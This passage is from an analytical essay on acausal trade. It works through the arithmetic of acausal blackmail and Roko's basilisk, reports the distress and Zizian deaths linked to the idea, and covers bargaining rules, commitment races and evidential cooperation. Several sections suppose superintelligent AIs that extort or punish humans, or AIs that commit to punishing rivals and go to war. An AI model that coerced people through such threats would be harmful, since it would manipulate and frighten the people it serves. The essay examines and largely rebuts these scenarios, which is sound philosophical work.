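| **A's policy is to refuse** | −10 | 0 |

A policy of paying has an expected cost of 2*f* + 2*g*, and a policy of refusing costs 10*f*. Refusing is better when 8*f* < 2*g*, that is, when

*f* < *g*/4.

If *g* is 0.2, the limit for *f* is 0.05. When *f* is 0.02, A loses 0.2 on average by refusing and 0.44 by paying. When *f* is 0.08, A loses 0.8 on average by refusing and 0.56 by paying, so a firm policy of refusal would be a mistake.

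The condition is demanding, but it assumes that A pays only when somebody is really threatening it. That fits ordinary blackmail, where the victim receives a letter. In acausal blackmail nobody sends a letter, so a victim who decides to pay must rely on its own reasoning, and it gives up 2 units even if there is no threatener. Refusing is then better whenever 10*f* is less than 2, which only requires *f* to be below 0.2, whatever *g* is. At *f* = 0.08, A still loses 0.8 units by refusing but now loses 2 by paying.

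A policy of refusing threats is a good defence only against agents who can predict it well. In the case where the victim can tell when it faces a threat, suppose the second kind of threatener predicts correctly only 90% of the time. It will then sometimes threaten a victim who refuses and suffers the consequences, and the limit on *f* falls from *g*/4 to *g*/10. If its accuracy is 5/6 or lower, refusing is no longer the better policy.

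One reason to expect *f* to be small is that an agent that threatens regardless profits only if enough of its victims give in. With the payoffs above, it gains 2 from each victim who gives in and loses 1 on each who refuses, so it needs more than a third of them to give in. If A reasons like other potential victims, A's refusal is also evidence that they refuse, which makes indiscriminate threats less profitable. The remaining threateners are those who predict badly or who enjoy the punishment for its own sake, and giving in to the second kind may not help.

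If the punishment is 1,000 units instead of 10, the first condition becomes *f* < *g*/499, and someone who imagines an eternity of torture can push the limit as close to zero as they like. This is how the basilisk frightens people who think it very unlikely to exist, and why so many writers compare it to Pascal's wager. But imagining a worse punishment doesn't make an agent that would inflict it more likely to exist. An imagined punishment can also be attached to any demand, including a demand not to build the AI.

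24sata makes a related point about two rival superintelligences, each of which punishes those who helped the other. Suppose helping the first AI means losing 2 units, and being punished by either AI means losing 10. Let *f*₁ be the chance of being punished for refusing to help the first AI, and *f*₂ the chance of being punished for helping it. Helping is worthwhile only if *f*₁ exceeds *f*₂ by more than 0.2, so refusing can be better even when it is somewhat more likely to be punished.

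Some people worry that they learned of the argument too late to commit to refusing. An EDT agent that knew for certain that it had been threatened and would be punished for refusing would give in, because losing 2 is better than losing 10. An updateless agent would refuse even then, because refusing is the better policy. But a person who has merely thought about a possible threatener has not learned that one exists. For them, refusing is still evidence that they have not been threatened, since a threatener who predicts accurately would not have chosen someone who refuses.

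None of this has been proved. The Alignment Forum entry says that nobody has formally defined a blackmail-free equilibrium and that UDT itself is not fully formalised. It also says that nobody has shown that agents following these theories do give in to blackmail. To refuse threats while accepting offers, an agent must be able to tell them apart. An agent that mistook B's offer of hospitals for a threat would lose 2 units by refusing it. Agents might also race to commit first, which is a problem for honest bargains too.

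### What the victim would have to know

Yudkowsky's other objection is that a threatener would rather bluff, getting the victim to believe in the punishment and comply without spending any resources on punishment. A victim with only a vague idea of the threatener can't tell a bluff from a real threat. The threatener has no reason to punish unless the victim's belief depends on what the threatener would really do.

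Suppose A would pay 2 units with probability 0.3, whether or not B intends to carry out its threat. B then collects 0.6 units on average. If B also spends 1 unit punishing each refusal, it spends 0.7 units on average and ends up worse off than if it had never made the threat. If it bluffs, it keeps the 0.6. Punishing refusals could be worthwhile only if A were much more likely to pay a threatener who meant it, and A would have to model B well enough to tell the difference. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried.

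This seems the best of the three objections, because it doesn't depend on CDT or on the victim's resolve. It also gets stronger as the gap between victim and threatener widens. A superintelligent AI might predict a human very well, but that wouldn't help the human understand the AI.

A critic on LessWrong asked why ignorance should rule out blackmail if it doesn't rule out trade. It should rule out both on the prediction route. A person who can't tell whether a distant AI would really punish them can't tell whether it would really reward them either, so they have no good reason to trade with it on that basis. The correlated-reasoning route needs much less knowledge, but it gives little support to threats. Suppose A and B reason alike, and each is equally likely to be the one able to threaten the other. If both threaten when they can and give in when threatened, each gains 2 half the time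 and loses 2 half the time. Each averages 0, the same as if they had left each other alone, whereas a policy of mutual help gets each of them 2.

This reason for restraint depends on the symmetry between the agents. An agent that knows it will always be the stronger party doesn't have it, and if its situation is very different from its victim's, their choices may also be only weakly correlated.

### Are the dismissals complete?

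Some LessWrong contributors think the standard answers are incomplete. One asked for a single clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion, no matter how deeply a person had already thought about it. That contributor found none of the replies conclusive.

Several replies argued that we have no idea what a superintelligence would want from us, so we can't know which actions would satisfy it. The questioner answered that a weak chess player can't predict a strong program's moves but can still expect it to value a queen above a pawn. Similarly, a threat might be more likely to come from an AI that wants people to help create it than from one that punishes them for helping. The questioner added that rival agents with conflicting demands might be clever enough to coordinate if they were clever enough to make threats across time. The questioner also rejected the comparison with Pascal's mugging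 because many people do expect a superintelligent AI to exist.

These points show that the possibilities need not cancel out exactly, but not that one should comply. One should comply only if the chance of punishment for refusing exceeds the chance of punishment for complying by more than the loss from complying divided by the loss from the punishment. The questioner suggested that even a 1% chance of torture was too much to ignore, but 1% was a figure of speech. Nobody in the exchange derived a probability from a model of how such an AI would decide, so the case for complying rests on how terrible the punishment is.

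Another contributor proposed a better test. Anyone who thinks acausal blackmail makes sense could write an agent, in code or something close to it, that reasons its way into being blackmailed, and then check each step. The agent would need an explicit account of what it knows about the threatener, which informal versions of the argument leave out.

The sceptics have shown that anyone who accepts acausal trade cannot dismiss acausal blackmail by saying "it makes no sense to punish the past". Refusing blackmail has disadvantages against some populations of threateners, and no one has proved that blackmail between well-informed artificial agents is impossible. For human beings, the victim's lack of knowledge is still a good answer to the problem.

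### Reported distress

These ideas have badly frightened some people. Roko reported that someone at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had terrible nightmares about such punishments. Yudkowsky gave the risk of more nightmares as one of his reasons for removing the post.

The most serious case involves Ziz LaSota and a small group of followers whom the press calls Zizians, an offshoot of the rationalist community that grew up around LessWrong. In *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, Beam (2025) reported for the New York Times that six people were dead, LaSota and her followers were in jail, and rationalists were asking whether their ideas had played a role. The Times also reported that LaSota had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, she would be tortured "until the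 end of the universe by a coalition of all unfriendly ...".

The AI in Roko's post punishes people who fail to help, but she feared she would be punished for helping. Two people can therefore start from the same idea and infer opposite demands, as one would expect if neither has any real information about the threatener.

It would be a mistake to blame the deaths on a thought experiment. New Humanist's *The rationalist murders* says the group never had more than about a dozen members and mentions reports of extreme practices, including sleep deprivation. It links the group to at least seven deaths, one more than Beam, perhaps because it includes a follower's earlier suicide. It also describes some of the attacks only as alleged and most of the cases as ongoing. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning skills, told the Times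 that she saw danger in the all-or-nothing belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. That belief has nothing to do with acausal trade. The basilisk was one of LaSota's preoccupations, but its influence can't be separated, from these accounts, from that of everything else in the group's life.

Critch has considered the milder and more common kind of distress. A few people told him that thinking about acausal trade had harmed the mental health of people they knew. He came to believe that the harm came mainly from poor framing, especially dwelling on the worst imaginable trades instead of healthy or normal ones. His evidence is second-hand, and he doesn't compare people who met the idea in different forms. But an article that opens by telling readers they are now targets could plausibly frighten someone in a way that a table of mutual gains would not. Critch also says that he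 knows of no powerful hazard in the subject that survives careful reasoning. One reply to the worried questioner on LessWrong offered more practical reassurance. It said that whether acausal extortion works on you is partly your own choice, because a threatener has an incentive only if people act on such thoughts, and you can decide not to.

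## Do the agents negotiate, and what holds them to a deal?

The parties to an acausal trade exchange no messages, offers or signatures. Their "deal" or "bargain" is an arrangement that each party works out alone and expects the other to work out too. Proponents are partly responsible for the impression that the parties talk to each other, because some of their terms suggest it. Heinen (2022) discusses a scenario in which AIs in separate universes hold "inter-universal negotiations", but each AI actually runs its own version of the talks inside its own universe and acts on the result. Treutlein writes of agents that "negotiate and enforce" an outcome by simulating each other, although he also says that ECL involves no explicit bargaining.

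### Can isolated agents communicate?

A LessWrong contributor asked whether isolated minds could communicate acausally. In the contributor's example, one sealed universe contains a complicated creature, X, and a simple stand-in for another complicated creature, Y. A second sealed universe contains Y and a simple stand-in for X. Each stand-in provably replies as the original would. X chats with the stand-in for Y, Y chats with the stand-in for X, and the two conversations match word for word. The contributor was inclined to say that X and Y were communicating.

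A critic replied that acausal trade is interesting because it doesn't need communication. Imagining possible minds in proportion to how likely you already think they are, the critic argued, teaches you nothing new about which ones exist, and imagining them in any other proportion misleads you. You could build a mind that knows the millionth digit of pi and ask it for the digit, but then you would be communicating causally with something in your own universe. The contributor answered that thinking can remove uncertainty without any new observation, so working through a simplified model of a distant universe may teach you something about it.

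By reasoning alone, A can work out how a certain kind of B would respond to a proposed deal, but A can't find out whether that kind of B exists unless A's existing information already implies it. The conversations between X and Y match only because somebody put the right stand-in in each universe. Forcing a change in one conversation would not alter the other, as with Carlsmith's two whiteboards.

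### Three deals and no way to confer

The agents must settle on the same deal without consulting each other, a problem that negotiation normally solves. In the two-agent example, there was only one way to cooperate. Suppose instead that A and B can choose among three deals, worth (4, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 3), with A's gain listed first. If they choose different deals, both get 0.

If each agent picks a deal at random, they choose the same one a third of the time and gain 1 unit each on average. Agents who reason identically can do worse. If both follow the rule "choose the deal that is best for me", A chooses (4, 2), B chooses (2, 4), and they get nothing. They need a rule that selects the same deal whichever agent applies it.

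An EDT agent can compare the deals by estimating how likely B is to match each choice. Let *m* be the probability that B chooses (3, 3) if A does, and *n* the probability that B chooses (4, 2) if A does. The even deal is worth 3*m* to A and the favourable one is worth 4*n*, so A should choose the even deal unless *n* is more than three-quarters of *m*.

The even deal looks like the obvious choice here, which makes it a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. Real deals are seldom so symmetrical. The Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, is a more general rule. It selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal (the disagreement point). If both agents would get 0 without a deal, the products are 4 × 2 = 8, 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the rule selects (3, 3).

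Adding the gains would not single out a deal, because all three deals add up to 6. Multiplying them also keeps the choice of deal from depending on the units. Isolated agents with different values have no common unit for measuring gains, so A's gains could just as well be written as twice the size. The deals then become (8, 2), (4, 4) and (6, 3). The deal that favours A now has the largest sum, and a rule of equal gains would select the one that favours B. The products are 16, 16 and 18, so the Nash solution selects the same deal as before.

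Treutlein reviews several conditions that a good rule for choosing a deal might meet. The deal should leave nobody worse off than having no deal, and it shouldn't be possible to make one agent better off without making another worse off. The result shouldn't depend on the units used to measure utility or on how the players are labelled, and removing a deal that the rule wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change it. When agents can also choose lotteries between deals, the Nash solution is the only rule that meets all these conditions. In a standard model of haggling, two people take turns making offers, with a tiny risk at each step that the talks collapse, and they also end up roughly at the Nash solution.

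Treutlein thinks these properties could make the Nash solution a Schelling point for distant agents. If humans look for a simple rule with plausible foundations and settle on this one, similar agents may do the same. He admits that this is a judgement about psychology that no theorem supports.

### When the agents use different rules

The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules select (3, 3) in the example above, but they can select different deals when the options are lopsided. Suppose the possible deals are worth (3, 6), (4, 4) and (6, 0). The products are 18, 16 and 0, so the Nash solution selects (3, 6). Each agent's best possible gain is 6, and (4, 4) gives each agent two-thirds of that, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution selects (4, 4).

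If A uses the Nash solution and B uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they choose different deals and get nothing, even though each has chosen the deal that is better for the other.

Agents who use the same rule can still choose different deals if they know different facts. Suppose A could have gained 1.5 units by staying out of the trade. Subtracting that from A's gain in each of the first three deals makes the products 5, 2 and 4.5, so A chooses (4, 2). If B doesn't know about A's alternative, B chooses (3, 3). Treutlein regards the choice of disagreement point as a basic unsolved problem for ECL. There are no talks to break down, so it isn't clear what "no deal" would mean.

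Agents whose choices don't match usually lose less than the zeros in these examples suggest. In ECL, each agent acts in its own part of the universe, and the benefits add up even if the agents had different compromises in mind. But some gains are lost. Treutlein proves that the agents can get all the available gains only if they all give the same relative weights to one another's values (the proof assumes that the range of options has no sharp corners). Suppose A helps B until giving B one more unit would take a full unit from A, while B stops as soon as giving up one more unit would create only 2 for A. B could then give up 1 more unit to create 2 for A, and A could give up 1.5 of those to create 1.5 for B, leaving each half a unit better off.

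Oesterheld suggested finding common weights by rescaling everybody's values so that they vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then maximising the total. Treutlein objects that this can require one player to give something up and get nothing in return. In his counterexample, the rescaled total is highest when the first player gives up 1 unit so that the second gains 3, so the first player would have no reason to take part.

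### When Treutlein's model allows cooperation

Agents in a large universe don't know one another's values, so Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem under uncertainty. Each agent knows its own type (its values and circumstances) and assigns probabilities to the other agents' types. A compromise specifies what each type should do, and each agent judges the compromise by how much it expects to gain, given those probabilities.

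He then asks which compromises could be stable among agents who treat their own choices as evidence. He uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which no agent would expect to do better by choosing differently, given what a different choice would indicate about the others. If the choices aren't linked, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to pursue their own values. If they can be linked, any compromise qualifies if it leaves every type at least as well off as it would be without one. The three deals we started with would all qualify. The theory therefore shows that cooperation can be rational but not which form it should take, so Treutlein turns to bargaining rules.

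The number of agents can decide whether cooperation is worthwhile. In one of his examples, there are two equally common types of agent. Each agent can either create 3 units for its own type and nothing for the other, or cooperate by creating 2 units for each. If everybody chooses alike and there is only one other agent, cooperating means giving up 1 unit yourself. You then gain 2 units if the other agent is of the other type and lose 1 if it is of your own, so on average you are half a unit worse off. Each additional agent adds half a unit to your expected gain, so with nine others, cooperating leaves you 3.5 units better off on average.

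The gains also depend on how common you think the other type is, and on how quickly extra resources lose their value. Treutlein compares two cases, both with many agents who follow the Nash solution. In one, value grows with the square root of the resources spent, so four times the resources produce twice the value. In the other, value grows with the logarithm, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. The table uses his formulas to show how much better off each type is, in percent, than if everybody had pursued only their own values. The logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources.

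| Chance that another agent is of the other type | Gain, square root | Gain, logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 41% | 93% |
| **25%** | 5% | 30% |
| **10%** | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, halving the chance from 50% to 25% removes almost nine-tenths of the gain. You expect to find fewer partners, and each partner does less for you because it expects to find fewer agents like you. The gain falls less in the logarithmic case because an agent that already has a lot loses little utility when it gives up a large share of its resources.

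These results assume that all agents start with the same probabilities over types and differ only because each has learned its own type. Treutlein calls this assumption unrealistic, at least for humans, and says that dropping it might reduce the gains further or "completely break the analysis". He also leaves out agents' uncertainty about which bargaining rule the others will use.

### Racing to commit

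So far the agents have looked for a rule that both could accept, but an agent might do better by settling on a hard bargain before the other has decided. If B works out that A will choose (4, 2) whatever happens, B can get 2 units by accepting or 0 by refusing. B accepts, and A gets 4 units instead of 3.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both agents see this. It focuses on agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. Such agents give in to anybody who has already committed, so each wants to commit first. The situation is like the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but they crash if both throw it out.

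Suppose A thinks B will commit to (2, 4) with probability *k*, whatever A does. If neither commits, they settle on (3, 3).

- Committing to (4, 2) is worth 4(1 − *k*) to A.
- Waiting is worth 3(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 3 − *k*.

Committing is better when *k* is below a third. If both agents think the other will probably wait, both commit and both get 0.

An agent can commit "first" even if it decides later in time. *The Commitment Races problem* explains that the order depends on what each agent has learned about the other when it decides. An agent that lives a million years later can still be first if the earlier agent thought about the later one before settling on a policy. This puts pressure on agents to commit before they have thought things through. The pressure is greater in acausal bargaining because others may be inferring how an agent reasons, which makes bluffing impossible.

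An honest disagreement about fairness can have the same result. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who tries to bully them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Years later they meet and go to war. In the lopsided example, this could happen if A thought the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution entitled it to 4 units and B thought the Nash solution entitled it to 6. Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to study them.

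Correlation between the agents makes racing to commit less attractive. If A thinks B is 70% likely to commit if A does, but only 10% likely if A waits, A's expected payoff is 1.2 from committing and 2.9 from waiting. The correlation discourages only agents that have noticed it, and an agent that hurries to commit before thinking about its partner may not have.

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get caught in these races. His remedy is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. If A considers (3, 3) fair and B insists on (2, 4), A accepts slightly less than three-quarters of the time. B then expects slightly less than the 3 units it would get from the fair outcome. If B had asked for only 3.1 units, A would accept about 97% of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness rarely prevents a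 deal.

This works well against an opponent that adjusts its demands to A's policy. But B may have committed long ago, expecting most agents to give in, in which case both get nothing at least a quarter of the time. Another participant, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's example into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. Kokotajlo expects truly rational agents to handle these situations well, but is less sure that the AI systems people build will be rational in that sense.

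Other remedies have similar gaps. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent could escape another agent's influence by committing before simulating it. Within days its author reported "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster. Another proposal would add a waiting period before commitments become binding, so that agents could withdraw incompatible ones. Its author concedes that this would create new races. Isolated agents would also have to infer each other's withdrawals, since they couldn't observe them.

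In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) tries to make failure less harmful instead of preventing it. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents bargain in a way that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In our example, A and B might bargain as before but arrange to get 1 unit each after a mismatch instead of 0. They wouldn't have to agree on what is fair. But if the smaller loss led either of them to demand more, the benefit could disappear. DiGiovanni warns that agents might undermine each other's incentives to accept such a change, or make binding commitments that rule it out before anyone proposes it.

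### Why not cheat at the last moment?

Even if both agents settle on the same deal, no court or reputation holds them to it, and neither will ever find out whether the other kept it. In the two-agent example, A could resolve to help, count on B's help, and then refuse at the last moment, hoping to get 3 units instead of 2.

The usual reply is that B's prediction covers any last-minute refusal. If B is right 90% of the time about what A finally does, an A that helps expects 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 units. An A that plans to help but backs out counts as refusing, and expects 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If the trade instead relies on A and B reasoning alike, an A that finds a clever reason to back out should expect B to find it too. Cheating works only if B is fooled or reasons differently, and A has not assumed either.

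This reply won't move a CDT agent, or an EDT agent that has already learned what B did.

The reply also fails if B's prediction is too coarse. B may know A's general character and be right about people who keep their word, yet miss sudden changes of mind. Suppose B still helps with probability 0.9 if A follows through, but with probability *h* if A backs out at the last moment. A does better by backing out when 3*h* is more than 1.7, so when *h* is above about 0.57. B therefore has to foresee at least about 43% of last-minute refusals to remove A's incentive to back out. Similarity can fail in the same way, because two people may think alike about cooperation but respond differently to a late temptation. A's final step is then little evidence about B's.

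Treutlein sets much of this problem aside by treating ECL as a single decision and assuming that agents can commit to the compromise and won't abandon it when they learn more about their situation. Proof-based cooperation avoids the problem because the program that B examines is the same program that acts.

Agents can also defect as a group. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players follow the Nash solution, which gives two of them 4.33 units each and the third 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two would get 5 each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the third out. In another example, two players gain by working together but harm a third who had benefited from their separate projects. Any deal that left the third player as well off as before would give the pair a reason to break away.

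### Shared norms instead of private deals

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on deals between two parties. He advises agents to aim at what many possible partners would value, and he describes an "acausal society" whose members help decide its norms. For example, they might agree to avoid harming outsiders or to refuse certain kinds of trade.

Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means seeking consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. Under such a norm, an alien civilisation should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. Critch sees moral philosophy as a rough version of the reasoning that would uncover these norms, since it asks what beings who reflect on how to behave would endorse. He doesn't claim that the norms enforce themselves.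 Humans often break them, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey them.

Norms would make the selection problem easier. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and each pair might need its own bargain, whereas a single norm could cover them all. A simple norm is also easier for agents to find independently than the terms of a particular exchange. But the agents still have to arrive at the same norm, and those with different interests may prefer different ones.

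One commenter on Critch's essay expected agents to lose interest in cooperating as their power grows. A powerless agent would gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, while an agent that knew nobody could match it would probably have no interest in cooperating. Most agents fall somewhere in between. Powerful agents may be unsure how they rank, though, and others may punish them for breaking norms even when doing so harms the punishers. The commenter saw no reason why these pressures should exactly cancel the advantage of power, and concluded that the norms of stronger agents should probably count for more. If so, Critch's acausal society might favour the strong, and its norms could be less gentle than he hopes.

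## How much do proponents claim, and what is disputed?

Summaries of acausal trade often merge four claims:

- Under stated assumptions, isolated agents can both gain by helping each other.
- A rational agent should act on a link between its choice and another agent's, even if neither choice causes the other.
- Enough suitable partners exist to make this worthwhile.
- People, or the AI systems they build, should change what they do now.

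The list runs from the safest claim to the most contested, and many people accept the early claims without the later ones.

### Can isolated agents both gain?

Hardly anyone denies that mutual help can benefit both agents. In the two-agent example, it leaves each agent 2 units above the baseline, and a CDT agent can see that from the table as easily as an EDT agent can. The theorems about FairBot show that suitably written programs reach such an outcome without an endless loop.

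The assumptions exclude some agents. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, the LessWrong version of the ECL introduction, guessed that much of the scepticism about ECL comes from people who don't care much about distant events. The reply conceded that ECL would matter less to such people.

A stranger must also be able to satisfy the partner's wishes from far away. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies by proponents, contrasts an agent that wants to eat ice cream with one that wants there to be green triangles. We can make green triangles here for the second agent, but we can do nothing for the first.

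Treutlein assumes that each agent's contribution adds to a total. This assumption fits the values of someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, but not those of someone who wants high average well-being, because the effect of one more happy person on the average depends on how everyone else is doing.

### Is it rational to act on the link?

Philosophers are divided on this claim. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem (the causal answer), and about 31% favoured taking one (the evidential answer). A secondary summary gives a narrower gap, with 29.9% for the causal answer and 27.1% for the evidential one.

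The survey is only indirect evidence about acausal trade. It included no question about whether to cooperate with a twin, and some people who take both boxes may find that case harder to dismiss, for the reasons Carlsmith gives.

Critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) object that it recommends acts that are evidence of good outcomes, even when the acts don't cause those outcomes. David Lewis called it "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the philosopher James Joyce holds that rational agents choose acts for what they cause rather than for what they indicate.

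Defenders of acausal reasoning respond with cases where following CDT seems to be a mistake. In one case, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you must take either Bet 1 or Bet 2 on a proposition P, which is that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +10 | −1 |
| **Bet 2** | +1 | −10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, so Ahmed argues that CDT must recommend it. But if you take Bet 1, P is false and you lose 1, while if you take Bet 2, P is true and you win 1. One reader of the FAQ saw no problem for CDT because they thought taking Bet 2 makes P true in an ordinary causal sense. The philosopher Brian Hedden accepts Ahmed's point but attributes the problem to CDT's reliance on causation. He prefers a theory based on what would be true if you acted differently, which does not recommend Bet 1.

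Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case in which a CDT agent predictably loses money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted the agent would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. She can't have predicted that the agent would buy both, so the agent must think at least one box has a 50% or better chance of holding $3. It values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But whichever box it buys holds the money only 25% of the time, so the box is worth $0.75 on average and the agent loses an average of $0.25.

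The day before the sale, the seller offers to cancel it for $0.20. The CDT agent expects to buy a box and lose money, so it pays her, although it could have kept its money by buying nothing. Versions of CDT in which the agent settles on a plan and sticks to it avoid this loss.

In a better-known case, from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT, he should arguably press it, since pressing won't make him a psychopath, but many people find this absurd. *Push the Button* defends CDT's answer. It argues that if the common intuition were right, rational preferences in another case would have to be circular, and that this is untenable.

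Accepting CDT isn't enough to reject acausal trade. Treutlein points to versions of CDT, due to Wolfgang Spohn and Roland Poellinger, that also count one copy's choice as evidence about the other's. Accepting FDT doesn't settle the dispute either. FDT has no clear formal definition for partners who are only roughly alike, and Sylvester Kollin has argued that it might not support the broad cooperation its proponents expect.

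A person who is unsure which theory is right might still act on the link because more is at stake if EDT is true. William MacAskill and colleagues call this the evidentialist's wager. In the earlier case of a million agents, helping left you 9 units ahead according to EDT, while CDT counts only the 1 unit you gave up. If the two theories' units are comparable, you should help if your confidence in EDT is above 10%. With a billion agents, the threshold falls to 0.01%. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* does not defend the wager at that extreme. It agrees that betting on a philosophical view one finds absurd is uncomfortable, but denies that anyone should be so confident in CDT.

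### Are there enough suitable partners?

The LessWrong entry on acausal trade states that the agents need not be identical or even similar, whereas ECL depends on partners who reason alike. The entry is right about trade in which agents predict each other, but humans can't predict a particular distant agent and have little reason to think that one has predicted them. Dropping the similarity requirement therefore adds few partners for people today, so the case for them to trade acausally depends on correlated reasoning.

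How much correlation is needed to justify cooperating depends on whose choices are correlated with yours. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or produce $3 to divide equally among everyone's values. Suppose your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose as you do, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

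- If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21, nearly all of it from like-minded agents who do the same.
- If you share, your values gain about $30, of which $29.70 comes from agents with other values.

Sharing is better here because your link to like-minded agents is only twice as strong as your link to the rest. If it were four times as strong, with the 0.2 points unchanged, sharing would bring in about $15.50 and taking the dollar would be better. The two options break even at a ratio of about three. That ratio rises to about 40 if sharing produces $30 instead of $3, so large gains from trade can make up for weak links to unlike agents. The introduction calls the true ratio "highly contested". Chi Nguyen, who co-wrote it, thinks the ratio favours cooperation.

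Jim Buhler thinks a human's decisions are linked mostly to those of agents who share that human's values. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, he argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if the agents hold compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and receive similar evidence. Suppose a near-copy of you has a 90% chance of meeting each condition and an alien has a 10% chance. If the conditions are independent, the near-copy meets all three 73% of the time and the alien 0.1% of the time, a ratio of more than 700. These figures are invented, but they show how just three demanding conditions can raise the ratio past either tipping point.

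Buhler compares linked decisions to resemblance between animals. Two animals that look and behave alike usually have a common ancestor, and only occasionally come from separate lineages that arrived at the same design. Likewise, if a distant agent decides as you do, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences, which probably gave it similar values too. In his example, Alice before lunch is clearly more likely to match Alice's choice after lunch than a random superrational agent elsewhere in the universe is, but she wants the same things, so there is nothing to trade. Buhler wrote this in 2023 and has since changed some of his views. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) also sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values.

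Proponents reply that reasoning tends to converge. If there is one correct way to reason, capable agents should find it wherever they started. If there isn't, successful agents may still come to reason in similarly effective ways. The second claim is doubtful because, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an acausal decision theory can maximise expected utility by its own standard without helping its followers acquire more resources. Such agents may therefore be no more successful than others, and could be rare.

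Different agents also face different choices, and their options don't come labelled "cooperate". Finnveden responds in *Asymmetric ECL* that agents can match at a more abstract level. Humans and aliens may share no concrete options, but both can decide to become more inclined to help other value systems. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives the example of an agent who can clap her hands or do nothing. If clapping gives money to someone else, she can see her choice as giving or keeping the money, which resembles the choices of agents whose options don't involve clapping.

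I expect that the more abstractly we describe a decision, the less we can infer from it about what a partner will do.

The FAQ reports unpublished work arguing that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant, but takes the view that these differences only reduce the gains.

The most powerful partners may also be the hardest to trade with. A superintelligent AI could do a lot to promote our values, but our choices may give us little evidence about its choices. If it has already worked out what we will do, its own decision gives it no further evidence about us.

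### What one person's choice reveals about another's

Egan's button is one way to test the link between two humans. A reader of the FAQ objected that if Paul is totally selfish, he is already more or less a psychopath by definition, so he learns nothing new by pressing the button. Paul is then like the smoker who has already noticed her craving, and the same problem can arise in a trade.

Suppose 90% of psychopaths would press and 1% of other people would. If Paul starts out 5% confident that he is a psychopath, pressing raises this to 83%. Rita, a stranger, has a 10% chance of sharing Paul's character, whether or not he is a psychopath, and otherwise has the usual 5% chance of being a psychopath. She is about 7 percentage points more likely to press if Paul presses than if he doesn't. If Paul instead starts out 99% confident that he is a psychopath, the gap is less than 1 point.

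Both gaps are much smaller than the one-third that the two-agent example requires, so Paul and Rita would have no basis for a trade. This fits Oesterheld's view that acausal reasoning rarely matters between people on Earth.

The reply is that self-knowledge does not remove all the evidence. Paul may know his own character well and still not know what he will conclude from an unfamiliar argument. If Rita is working through the same argument, his conclusion is some evidence about hers. Ahmed makes a related point in defending EDT, which relies on the evidence an agent's choice gives that agent, given everything else the agent knows, and not on statistics about which people behave alike. A study showing that generous people tend to act alike would therefore not establish the link that ECL needs. Nobody has measured how much evidence is left once people account for their own inclinations.

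### Does voting count?

Voting looks like an everyday example of acausal trade. A commenter on *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* noted that citizens often vote in the hope that others will too and that the group will benefit.

In a LessWrong discussion, one participant doubted that many people vote for any such reason and suggested that most are like rocks with "Vote" or "Don't vote" painted on them. The participant still wanted to count this as acausal coordination, because there are only small steps from painted rocks to agents with simple rules, and from those to AIs that reason about each other. Another participant thought this stretched the term, and that coordination is acausal only if an agent accurately models what would follow from choosing differently and the model affects its choice.

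That test excludes the rocks, but it is too broad. Someone who imagines a meal at each of two restaurants before choosing one also models the result of choosing differently. The definition of acausal trade also requires isolated parties, an inference about the other's choice, and a benefit to both.

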